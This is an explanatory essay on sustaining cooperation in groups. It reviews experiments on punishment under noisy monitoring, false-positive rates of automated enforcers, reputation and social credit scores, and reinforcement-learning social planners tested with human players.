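An AI enforcer would replace many punishers with one. Resentment of generous members and fear of retaliation, two of the causes of trouble in the previous section, would not affect its decisions. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) tested the effect of centralization alone, with a human as the central enforcer.

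In an experiment in Bonn, 240 students played in groups of five for 30 rounds. Four members could contribute to a pot, and the fifth shared in it without contributing. In half of the groups, the four contributors could punish each other, while in the other half only the fifth member could punish. Everyone in a group saw the same signals, which were accurate 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

The single punisher didn't systematically target people who appeared to have contributed more than average, but peers did in two of the three conditions. Inaccurate signals still lowered contributions under both peer and single-punisher enforcement, and the single punisher's decisions became less systematic as the signals got worse. When signals were 75% accurate, groups with peer punishment punished more in the first half and contributed more in the second than groups with a single punisher, but their earnings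 did not differ significantly. With only eight groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. It still suggests that removing spite from punishment doesn't make up for inaccurate information.

Unlike a single human enforcer, an automatic one applies the same rule every time. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) let groups of five in Hangzhou vote between peer punishment and a computer that fined apparent free-riders 16 points and charged each member 3 points a round. Members contributed either 20 points or nothing, with m = 0.4, and some groups faced 10% errors in both directions. At that error rate, the formula gives a minimum fine of 15, so the 16-point fine was just enough.

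Errors reduced average earnings by about 12% when the computer imposed fines and by about 20% when members punished each other. Wrongful fines alone would have reduced each contributor's earnings by 1.6 points a round, about 4% of what a fully cooperating member could earn. Most of the 12% loss must therefore have had another cause, probably members who stopped contributing even though contributing would still have earned them more.

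About half of the groups chose the computer over peer punishment when neither made errors, and about 70% did when both made errors. That shift is significant in only one of the four votes. The researchers think some people would rather suffer a mistake by an impersonal system than one by a peer, and would rather not decide for themselves whether to punish someone who may be innocent. This favors automatic enforcement, but only if the computer is at least as accurate as the peers. When only the computer made errors, its share of the votes fell to about 30%.

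### Why most flags can be wrong

An enforcer that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 50 of whom are free-riders, and the enforcer misjudges 10% of the free-riders and 10% of the contributors. It flags 45 of the 50 free-riders and 95 of the 950 contributors. That makes 95 of its 140 flags wrong, or 68%.

The cause is the small number of free-riders, which statisticians call a low base rate. It gets worse as enforcement succeeds.

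| Free-riders among 1,000 members | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The deterrence formula doesn't include the number of free-riders, so a fine of 15 remains necessary however few there are. If the fine works perfectly, only contributors ever pay it. It may still be worth 1.5 points a round, because it keeps them contributing. But nobody in that position should treat a flag as proof of guilt, and a manager who dismissed everyone the system flagged would be dismissing mostly good workers.

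The raw count can also mislead, because a manager who sees 140 flags may conclude that 14% of members are free-riding when the true figure is 5%. If the enforcer publishes the count, conditional cooperators will see a cheating rate almost three times the real one, which could by itself lower contributions. An operator who knows the error rates can calculate the true share, since (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.05, but this doesn't identify which members are free-riding.

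Checking each flag a second time greatly reduces wrongful fines, if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If the enforcer fines people only when both checks flag them, the false-positive rate falls to 1% (10% of 10%) and the false-negative rate rises to 19%. The fine needed is still 15 points, because the two rates still sum to 20%, but contributors lose an average of 0.15 points instead of 1.5. Among the 1,000 members with 50 free-riders, only about 19% of fines are wrong. A good appeal procedure could have much the same effect.

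### When one system makes all the judgments

That calculation assumes that observers make errors independently. In the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, the software drew each observer's errors separately. If three observers each have a 10% chance of misreading a member's contribution, at least two will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and all three only 0.1% of the time. A mistaken punishment usually comes from just one observer, so it is a third of what all three would impose. If all three rely on a single AI system's record with the same 10% error rate, they all see the same errors, and the member mistakenly receives the full penalty 10% of the time.

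Running the same model again is a poor second check, because whatever misled it the first time is still there. Requiring people to agree on each punishment lets them overrule a spiteful member, but it may not help much against mistakes if they all rely on the same record. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) tested a game with noisy public monitoring in which a punishment took effect only if several members agreed to it. This requirement did not improve cooperation. A later experiment by Ambrus and Greiner had more success with majority votes, although noise still lowered earnings.

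Human observers are not fully independent, because they gossip and share prejudices. The advantage of having many observers depends on how independent they are. A group of colleagues who have all heard the same rumor may be no more reliable than one faulty machine.

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Speech recognition, for example, often handles some accents and dialects worse than others. In an invented example, a headset system checks whether staff greet customers politely. It wrongly flags 6% of the polite shifts worked by 900 employees, and 46% of those worked by another 100 employees whose accent it handles badly. The overall false-positive rate is 10%, which is the figure a vendor would probably quote.

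With the fine at 15 and a false-negative rate of 10%, most employees lose 0.9 points a shift to wrongful fines, and the misheard employees lose 6.9. Being polite saves misheard employees only 6.6 points in fines, (1 − 0.46 − 0.10) × 15, which is less than the 12 points they lose through the effort, so they no longer have an incentive to be polite. Some may give up. The system will then flag them correctly, and its records will make the earlier wrongful flags seem correct too.

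A common safeguard is to wait for a pattern before acting. Suppose the employer acts only after six flags in 20 shifts. A polite employee in the larger group has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting six false flags, while a polite employee with the misheard accent has about a 95% chance. Waiting for repeated flags filters out random errors, but it makes systematic errors look like strong evidence. The same thing can happen across workplaces. If several employers use the same model, a worker it misjudges can't escape the problem by changing jobs.

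An overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to whether an enforcer is safe to use. A buyer would need separate false-positive and false-negative rates for each group of people the system will judge, measured on cases where someone has established what really happened. For speech, a person can check by listening to the recording, but for something like "being a team player", it is hard to say what a correct answer would be, and without one, no one can measure the error rate.

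### Would people pay for better information?

The strongest argument for AI monitoring is that it could make these errors rarer. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% lowers the necessary fine from 20 points to 13.3 and saves each contributor 3.3 points a round in wrongful fines, more than a quarter of the gain from cooperation. A group should therefore be willing to pay quite a lot for more accurate monitoring.

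In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019) examined whether people seek accurate information before punishing others. In Hamburg, 240 students played a four-person game for 20 rounds with signals that were only 50% accurate. Before each round, every member could pay to raise the accuracy of their own signals to 75% or 100%. Full accuracy cost 0.4 points in some groups and 2 points in others.

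Almost nobody bought the halfway option of 75% accuracy. The averages imply that members bought full accuracy somewhat more than half of the time at the low price, and a little more than a quarter of the time at the high one. The researchers had calculated that someone who only wanted to enforce cooperation at the lowest cost would often choose 75%, so buying everything or nothing fits better with wanting to avoid punishing the wrong person. Members who bought no information also mostly refrained from punishing. This suggests a more favorable reading of the Bonn result, in which people will punish on bad evidence when they have no alternative, but many prefer good evidence if it is cheap.

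Cheap information also seems to have helped cooperation, at least when members could see who bought it. In those groups, members contributed an average of 15.3 points at the low price and 9.4 at the high price. When purchases were private, the difference was smaller and not significant (14.7 against 12.7). Members probably took a visible purchase as a warning. Monitoring, like punishing, has a free-rider problem, since each member would prefer that someone else pay. A shared AI system could solve this by splitting the cost among all members.

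This is a good argument for accurate monitoring, but not yet for any particular product. The experimenters guaranteed the accuracy that the students bought, whereas AI has mostly made observation cheaper. If the cost of observation falls faster than the error rate, groups may punish more often on evidence that is no better.

A group that lacks good evidence about individuals may still know its total output. In *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018), members could commit in advance to punishing the whole team if total output missed a target. This produced more cooperation than peer punishment based on noisy individual signals. It also requires no surveillance of individuals, but it deliberately punishes contributors for other people's free-riding, which a faulty enforcer does by mistake.

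## Do published reputation scores help people cooperate?

Groups can use fines and deductions to encourage members to contribute, but members can also help those who have helped others and turn away those who haven't. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity because the reward comes from someone other than the person who was helped. It works only if people know each other's records. People in a small group can rely on memory and gossip for this, while a large group can use a reputation score, which is a number or grade that sums up a member's past conduct and affects how others treat that member.

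### How a record makes helping pay

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when reputation is enough to sustain cooperation. In their model, people meet in random pairs, and one of the two can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to themselves. In the simplest version, a person's record shows only whether they helped the last time they had the chance. Some people never help, and the rest help everyone except those they know to have refused.

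Suppose a partner knows a person's record with probability q. A partner who knows the record gives b to someone who helped and nothing to someone who refused. A partner who doesn't know it helps either way. A good record is therefore worth q × b, and it costs c to keep, so cooperation can be stable only if

q > c / b

People also have to meet often enough to receive the reward, which requires an average of more than (bq + c) / (bq − c) rounds.

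| Chance of knowing a partner's record | Rounds needed if help is worth 10 times its cost | Rounds needed if help is worth twice its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 5 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.5 | No number is enough |
| 20% | 3 | No number is enough |
| 10% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Group size affects q, the probability of knowing another member's reputation. In one set of simulations, about ten bystanders saw each act, however large the group was. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. A published score removes this limit, since a member of a group of 10,000 can look up a stranger as easily as a neighbor.

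People seem to behave roughly as the model assumes. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which 80 Swiss students could pay 2 francs to give another student 4, after seeing that student's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had helped more often than those who received nothing. Withholding help is also gentler than a fine, because nobody's earnings go down, but the group misses a gain of 2 francs each time someone refuses.

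### When refusing is fair

A simple score adds a point when someone helps and removes one when someone refuses. This penalizes people for refusing to help free-riders, even though those refusals help make the system work. Suppose Bob gets ten requests to cover a shift, two of them from a colleague who never covers for anyone. If Bob turns down those two and accepts the rest, he scores 6, the same as someone who turned down two deserving colleagues. To score 10, he would have to help the free-rider too.

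Theorists have proposed several rules for judging how people treat someone with a bad reputation.

| Rule | Helping a low scorer | Refusing a low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Staying | Reputation unchanged | Reputation unchanged |

Theorists have identified eight rules, out of 4,096 candidates, that keep cooperation stable. All eight count it as good when a member in good standing refuses to help one in bad standing. People don't fully agree that such refusals are good. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports a survey in which 600 people in Japan judged someone who helped or refused a colleague, a neighbor or a player in a game. The median rating for refusing a bad person was 9 in all three settings,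 the midpoint of a scale from 3 to 15. The median for helping a bad person was 11 or 12.

When money is at stake, people can be harsher. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, the researchers secretly told one player in each group to refuse everyone. Players who refused to help this person lost help from others almost as often as image scoring predicts. They seem to have expected this, because they made up for it by refusing other people less often. Milinski thinks people use the cruder rule because the fairer one requires too much information. To judge whether Bob's refusal was fair, an observer has to know whether the colleague had refused others, and whether those refusals were fair.

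Software with a complete log could follow that chain, which is an advantage over memory, but it could also pass on its own mistakes. If it wrongly gives Alice a bad score, stern judging and shunning will then mark down everyone who helps her. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes the staying rule, which avoids this because nothing people do to a low scorer changes their own reputation. The rule is also close to how Yamamoto's participants judged refusals, which they saw as neutral, so it looks like a sensible default for an automatic score.

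### Being identifiable

A group may not need a formal score if members can see who is doing what. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They used Clean Up, a video game in which five players pick apples in an orchard. The apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and nobody can clean and pick at the same time. Each of the 120 participants played seven two-minute episodes in which players could identify each other and seven in which they couldn't. In the identifiable episodes, each player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned recently. In the anonymous ones, the other players all looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar.

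Identifiable groups cleaned more and earned more (p < 0.0001 for both). They also took turns at the river more often, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. AI agents trained to dislike doing less cleaning than the group average showed the same pattern. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had already reported the experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

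Reputation may not explain the whole difference. In both conditions, players could spend 4 points to take 40 from someone else, and it is much easier to penalize the right person when players have different colors. Knowing who has just cleaned also makes it easier to take turns, even among people who don't care what others think of them.

Turn-taking also makes scores harder to design. At any moment, most members of a well-organized group are picking apples while they wait for their turn to contribute. A score based only on the last few seconds would wrongly rate them as free-riders.

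### A score that raised trust

Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024), in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, tested a formal score in Munich. They put 156 people, mostly students, into groups of four and analyzed data from 148 of them. In each round, the software paired members at random and gave both 10 units. One could send any number of units to the other, the software doubled them, and the receiver decided how many to return. If the sender sent all 10, the receiver had to return 15 of the 20 for both to earn the same. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness.

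In two of the three conditions, receivers had a grade from A to E based on what they had returned so far, and senders could look it up. Everyone started with 1,000 points and an A. A receiver who kept all 20 units lost 38 points, while one who returned 15 lost none. In the opaque version, members knew only the grades. In the transparent version, they also knew their own points and the range for each grade, and got hints about the deductions. The third condition had no grades, only reminders to be fair.

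| | Reminders only | Opaque grade | Transparent grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Average share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest earner, per round | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

The opaque grade made receivers somewhat more trustworthy but didn't make senders more trusting. The transparent grade did both. It also raised groups' earnings, though probably by less than the paper reports. Reported earnings per round are 13.14 with reminders, 13.42 with the opaque grade and 14.95 with the transparent one. But each unit sent adds only half a unit to average earnings, so the 7.92 units sent with the transparent grade should produce earnings of 13.96. The 14.95 may be a misprint. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because there were only 39 groups, and members of each group influenced each other.

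Low scorers fared worse under the transparent grade. Among senders who looked up the grade, those in the transparent version sent about 6.7 units less to someone with a C than to someone with an A, compared with 3.5 units less in the opaque version. Loefflad and colleagues suggest that people punish more firmly when they understand what a grade means. Much of this harshness is how the score works, because people would have no reason to keep an A if a C had no consequences. The 6.7 figure is a rough estimate because few people had low grades in the transparent version.

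### A score that lowered it

Genevsky (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, which reports three preregistered studies. Participants first answered questions about their education, finances, social status and moral behavior, modeled on the criteria of real social credit systems. The software then randomly assigned each participant a grade of A, B or C, which never changed, and participants were told that it was based on their answers.

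In the first study, 1,116 online workers played ten rounds of a public goods game with m = 0.75, with new partners each round and no feedback between rounds. Seeing grades lowered the average contribution by 1.83, probably in cents out of a 50-cent bonus. The partners' own grades had a much larger effect. Genevsky's estimate implies that people gave about 17 cents less when their three partners had Cs than when all three had As. A holders cut their contributions most, and only A and B holders gave significantly less than people who saw no grades.

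The second study used a trust game with 773 students. Senders sent 0.17 fewer credits out of 10 when they saw grades. This is weak evidence that grades reduce trust, because the round without grades always came first and people may have become less generous as the game went on. More worryingly, receivers returned about 0.4 credits less for each step down in the sender's grade, even when the amount sent was the same.

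### Why the results differ

| | Munich | Genevsky |
|---|---|---|
| What the grade was based on | What the person had returned in this game | Chance, though participants believed it was a survey |
| Could conduct change it? | Yes | No |
| What cooperating earned | More trust from later partners | Nothing |
| Overall effect | More cooperation, if members understood the grade | Slightly less cooperation |
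| Effect on people with low grades | Others sent them less | Others gave, sent and returned less |

In Genevsky's games, generosity couldn't raise a player's grade from C to A, and a player with an A could keep everything without losing the grade. The grades gave people a reason to treat each other differently but no reason to behave better. The study therefore tested labels and provides little evidence about accurate records of conduct. The Munich grades were accurate records, at least of what people had returned.

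This is the most likely explanation, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Those in Munich met the same three people repeatedly, while Genevsky's participants always had new partners. A cleaner test would use one game, with earned grades for some groups and random grades for others.

Genevsky's result still matters outside the laboratory because participants believed the grades meant something. An inaccurate score can divide people as much as an accurate one, without improving their conduct.

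### Scores that mix in status or income

Many real scores fall somewhere between these two experiments, because they combine conduct with other information. Nowak and Sigmund's condition can be extended to give a rough idea of what this does. Let d be how much helping, instead of refusing, raises a person's chance of a good grade. A good deed is then worth q × d × b, and cooperation needs

q × d > c / b

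The value of d is 1 for a perfect record of conduct, 0 for Genevsky's random grades, and 0.8 for grades with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% each. If helpfulness decides the grade for 30% of people and income decides it for the rest, d averages 0.3. At that average, helping leaves the helper worse off when the recipient gains twice what the helper gives up, even if everybody sees the grades, but it still leaves the helper better off when the recipient gains ten times what the helper gives up.

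The score works less well for some people than the average suggests. For people whose income fixes their grade, d is 0, so the score gives them no reason to cooperate. If their grade is low, others will also give them less in return for the same generosity. Genevsky's C holders still contributed more than the A holders, but they played for only one session and didn't see what others did to them, so it would be risky to assume that people would stay as generous for years.

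A composite score might still predict something useful to a lender, such as whether a borrower will repay, but that doesn't make it a good way to encourage cooperation.

### Scores that follow people elsewhere

Using a score in more settings makes a good reputation more valuable. Milinski describes groups of six that alternated between a public goods game and a helping game, using the same pseudonyms in both. Players who hadn't contributed to the pot received less help in the next round, and contributions stayed high. When the experimenters announced that there would be no more helping rounds, contributions collapsed.

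A follow-up gave each player two names for the public goods game, and only one name carried over to the helping game. People contributed much more under the name that carried over. This is good evidence that reusing a reputation in a second setting strengthens the incentive to contribute. It also suggests that a score describes how people behave when their reputation is at stake, which may be a poor guide to how they behave unobserved. Both games involved paying to benefit others, so the result doesn't justify using a record of helpfulness to decide who gets an apartment.

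Reuse also multiplies the harm from errors. With error rates of 10%, the earlier formula gave a necessary fine of 15 points. Suppose a bad grade leads to a 15-point loss at work, and three other organizations see the grade and each impose the same loss. The total is then 60 points, although 15 was enough to deter free-riding. Contributors lose an average of 6 points a round to wrongful flags, half of what they gain from cooperation, instead of 1.5. Reuse can therefore help when the original setting lacks an adequate sanction, but otherwise it mostly adds overreach.

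People with low scores are likely to object. In earlier work that Loefflad and colleagues cite, using a score outside its original context caused strong disagreement between people with good and bad scores. Keeping a score in that context is a reasonable safeguard, but it depends on how narrowly someone defines the context. It also doesn't protect low scorers within the context, as the Munich results show.

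### Recovering from a low score

How long a low score lasts depends largely on the formula the designer chooses. One good deed repairs a score that reflects only the last act, but if the score is a running total, it takes five good deeds to cancel five refusals. In the version of Clean Up for AI agents, each past contribution lost half its weight every 23 steps of a 1,000-step episode. According to Loefflad and colleagues, the Munich score could only fall.

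A score that can't recover is wasteful. If a receiver in Munich drops to a C and then always shares equally, they still receive 6.7 fewer units each time. This leaves the receiver and the sender each about 3.4 units worse off, because units double only when they are sent. The incentive to improve may also vanish. In the transparent version, senders treated a D no worse than a C, so someone with a C had little to lose by dropping to a D.

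A record doesn't need to last long to deter people from refusing to help. In the simple model, a person who refuses saves c but then loses q × b on average each time they need help while their record is bad. If help is worth twice its cost and partners know the record half of the time, the loss exceeds the saving after two such occasions. A longer record may be justified if past refusals predict future ones, but the operator should have to show that they do. People can exploit a very short record by refusing whenever it is convenient and doing one good deed before they ask for help.

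Changing a person's score may not be enough if people keep judging them by the old one. In Genevsky's third study, 557 students rated players after seeing both their grade and their contribution. Contributing $10 instead of nothing raised a player's trustworthiness rating by about two points on a seven-point scale, although Genevsky calls the bias against low grades resistant to contrary evidence. The increase was roughly 0.8 points larger for players with an A than for players with a C, so generous C players could improve their reputation, but more slowly than equally generous A players.

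Recovery also requires an opportunity to behave well. In the Munich game, a receiver whom nobody trusted had nothing to return and so couldn't show that they had changed. Likewise, a Domino's driver who loses access to the system, as Kearney describes, has no more trips on which to earn a better score.

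## Can an AI system learn to sustain cooperation?

People wrote the rules behind the fines, scores and grades described so far. Developers can also let a social planner choose the rule. A social planner is an AI system that learns to set allocations or connections in a group to improve a group-wide outcome, such as total earnings. Overlapping teams at Google DeepMind have tested three such planners on people, and each did better overall than the standard rules it was first compared with.

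### How researchers train a planner

A planner learns by trial and error, which takes far more games than people could play. The researchers therefore train it on simulated players:

1. People play the game under various rules, and the software records every choice.
2. The researchers train neural networks to predict what a person will do next from what that person can see. These networks become the simulated players.
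3. The planner runs a huge number of games with the simulated players. After each batch, the training software adjusts it so that decisions that led to a higher score become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the score measures whatever goal the researchers chose.
4. The researchers freeze the planner and test it on new people, whose choices can go back into step 2 for another cycle.

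For the first of the three planners, step 3 took about ten million simulated games. Step 2 is the weak point. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), notes that results from a simulated economy are only as good as its simulated people. The test on real people therefore matters much more than the planner's results in training.

### A rule that won votes

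In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes by deciding how to divide the pot in the familiar four-person game with m = 0.4. In this version, one member received 10 coins a round while the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each.

It competed against three simple rules. The first splits the pot equally, as in the standard game. The second pays members in proportion to how much they contributed, and the third in proportion to the share of their endowment they contributed. In this invented round, the members contribute 11 coins and the pot grows to 17.6.

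| Member | Endowment | Contribution | Equal split pays | Paying by amount | Paying by share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, gives half | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Poor, gives everything | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Poor, gives half | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Poor, gives nothing | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The equal split pays the free-rider as much as anyone else. Paying members by the amount they contribute removes the reason to free-ride but leaves the original inequality in place. Paying them by the share of their endowment they contribute rewards poor members for their effort, but here the rich member gets back only 4.4 coins for contributing 5. In a preliminary experiment, poor members learned to give more under this rule, but rich members' contributions stayed flat, which kept the pot small.

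In the main experiment, people played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for four more paid rounds. The planner's rule won 66% of the votes against the equal split, 61% against paying by amount and 54.5% against paying by share of endowment. When the rich member had five times as much as each of the others, the planner's rule won 47% against paying by share of endowment, which was statistically a tie.

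The winning rule mostly paid members according to the share of their endowment they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. This is a sanction, but it wastes fewer coins than peer punishment because the withheld coins go to other members instead of disappearing. The planner had no memory of earlier rounds, so a member who gave nothing in one round could earn a full payout in the next.

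Training on imitations of people mattered when endowments were unequal. A second planner, trained on simulated players who only maximized their own earnings, paid out mainly to the three poorer members, who are a majority. The rich member soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57% of voters preferred the planner trained on imitations. When endowments were equal, the two planners did about equally well.

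People did worse than the planner at the same job. The researchers gave 61 former players about an hour of training as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players, who didn't know which referee was human, gave the planner 62% of their votes. The human referees based payouts less on what members had contributed than the planner did, and they gave too little to poor members who had been generous.

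Winning votes is a debatable goal because, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, a planner trained this way could favor a majority at a minority's expense. They also reject "AI government" and see the method as a way to generate policies that people would then decide whether to adopt.

### Keeping free-riders in good company

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) tested the second planner in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, which put people in networks of 16 for 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperated, paying 0.05 per neighbor to give each one 0.10, or kept the money. The planner then recommended links to make or break, which players could accept or refuse, but it never moved anyone's money.

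The researchers compared the AI system with a network that never changed, with random recommendations, and with a strategy that first cuts links between cooperators and free-riders and then links cooperators to each other. Across all conditions, about 70% of players cooperated at the start.

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 11 | 42.8% |
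| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Isolate free-riders | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The planner almost always recommended creating links between cooperators and breaking links between free-riders. When a cooperator and a free-rider weren't linked, it recommended a link 58% of the time, and when they were, it recommended breaking the link 50% of the time. It was more lenient toward free-riders early on. The average free-rider received 1.4 recommendations a round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four.

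Free-riders therefore ended up at the edge of the network with only a few neighbors, nearly all of whom cooperated, while cooperators had many neighbors, including both cooperators and free-riders. Free-riders' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators, so this arrangement didn't punish them financially. A free-rider with three cooperative neighbors earns 0.30 a round and would earn 0.15 less by cooperating. Under the isolating strategy, by contrast, the financial advantage of free-riding gradually disappeared, but cooperation still declined.

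McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform made up for the missing financial incentive. This fits how conditional cooperators behave in the public goods game. If someone has started free-riding because others let them down, connecting them to a few reliable neighbors may do more to restore their cooperation than grouping them with other free-riders.

But the planner had little chance to find a different approach in training. The simulated players followed simple formulas fitted to people's choices in the comparison groups. Their chance of cooperating depended on a personal disposition, the number of neighbors they had, and how many of those neighbors cooperated. Earnings didn't enter the formula, so the planner couldn't have learned to discourage free-riding by making it unprofitable, even if that works well on people. The results from human groups show that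 the lenient approach works, but not that it is the best available.

The comparison with isolation is also less clear than it appears in the table. The isolating strategy is based on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which hand-programmed bots reshaped links from inside the network. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% in that experiment, a far better result than the same idea produced in McKee's version. The two set-ups differ, so the gap between isolation and leniency may depend a lot on their details.

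Follow-up experiments ruled out one simpler explanation, that the planner sustained cooperation only because its networks had unusually many links. When the researchers created as many links without regard to who cooperated, cooperation fell. It fell even faster when they linked as many players as possible.

The researchers also wrote a simple version of the planner's strategy, which used only the two players' last choices and the round number. For a cooperator linked to a free-rider, it recommended breaking the link with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the simple version supported cooperation about as well as the neural network.

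### A planner in charge of a shared pool

The third planner had the most power, because it decided what each member had to work with. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave groups of four a common pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner allocates some or all of the pool to the members, who keep part of what they receive and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200:

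new pool = min(200, old pool − total allocated + 1.4 × total returned)

If the planner hands out everything and members return about 71% (1/1.4), the pool stays full, and each member receives 50 units and keeps 14.3 each round. If everyone returns only half, the pool shrinks by 30% a round. The group then keeps a total of about 333 units before the pool runs out, compared with nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds with a full pool.

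The hand-written rules were all versions of one formula:

allocation = w × pool ÷ 4 + (1 − w) × pool × (member's last return ÷ all members' last returns)

Everyone gets the same allocation when w = 1, while allocations are proportional to what members returned in the previous round when w = 0. In the first experiment, 160 groups played 40 rounds, with 40 groups in each of four conditions. The planner aimed to maximize the total amount that members kept. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in what members kept, with 0 meaning everyone kept the same amount.

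| | Equal (w = 1) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games still going in round 40 | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Gini coefficient | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | Just under 0.4 | Just over 0.2 |

Equal allocation kept inequality low mainly by leaving everyone with little. The proportional rule kept many games going, but never with all four members still taking part. With the learned planner, all four were still active in more than half of the games that lasted. Groups under the planner also kept about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, which was the best hand-written rule.

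The players couldn't talk, vote or sanction each other. Chat mattered so much in the 360-version experiment that a fair comparison for the planner would be a group that can discuss how much to return, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Poverty traps

The proportional rule can permanently exclude a member, even though it sounds fair. As long as the pool is below its limit, the formula gives each member 1.4 times what they returned in the previous round, so the common pool works like four private accounts. Someone who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, and then has nothing to return in any later round.

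A member who always returns only half is also shut out, but more slowly. Starting with 50 units, that member will receive 35, then 24.5, and after 11 rounds less than one unit. The software didn't let players return anything from less than one unit, so the member can no longer take part. This is a poverty trap, in which having little prevents someone from getting more. A Domino's driver locked out of the app is in a similar position.

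The learned planner often excluded people, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it tended to make them a generous offer. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Under the proportional rule, a member's allocation depends only on their last return, whereas the planner's offers were better at predicting what a member would return next. This suggests that the planner used generous offers to draw people back in.

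By a rough calculation, a three-round exclusion can be enough to make free-riding unprofitable. When the pool is full and everyone returns 71%, a member who suddenly keeps all 50 units gains 35.7 but would lose 42.9 by missing three rounds. Lasting exclusion adds little deterrence. It protects the pool from members who would never contribute, but it also shuts out those who would have started contributing.

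The difference becomes much larger when the enforcer makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags a contributor in 10% of rounds. If exclusion is permanent, the contributor has only a 1.5% chance of getting through 40 rounds without being excluded. If exclusion lasts three rounds, the contributor misses about 23% of the game, which is still a heavy loss, but stays in the group. None of the three planners faced this problem, because the software recorded every choice exactly. A planner trained on faulty records might learn to exclude people less readily, but nobody has tested this on people.

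The stakes were also tiny. Three rounds of exclusion cost a player at most about 34 pence at the experiment's exchange rate. Excluded players could not explain themselves or appeal, which would matter much more if a week's wages were at stake.

### A simple rule that did about as well

A neural network that decides who gets what is hard to explain to the people it excludes. Koster and colleagues therefore looked for a simple rule with the same main features. They kept the allocation formula but let w depend on how full the pool was:

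w = (pool ÷ 200)^22

The researchers chose the exponent 22 because it produced the highest total for the simulated players. This exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Units in the pool | Share of the pool divided equally | Units for a member who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 170 | 3% | 1.2 |
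| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

A free-rider is therefore excluded while the pool is low and returns once the others have refilled it. The large exponent matters because a member who returns too early receives too little to contribute anything useful.

In a second experiment, the simple rule and the planner both left members with more than the proportional rule did, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule also produced less inequality. The researchers then retrained the planner on 990 games and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. The planner's groups kept somewhat more but again shared it less equally. Which is better depends on how much equality is worth, and the planner can't be used to decide that because the researchers trained it to maximize the total.

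Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they would rather have played under it again. But the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked and had deliberately described only the planner's goal, so some of the rule's popularity may come from the explanation. Being easy to explain would still be a practical advantage, since nobody has an equally short and accurate account of what the planner's neural network does.

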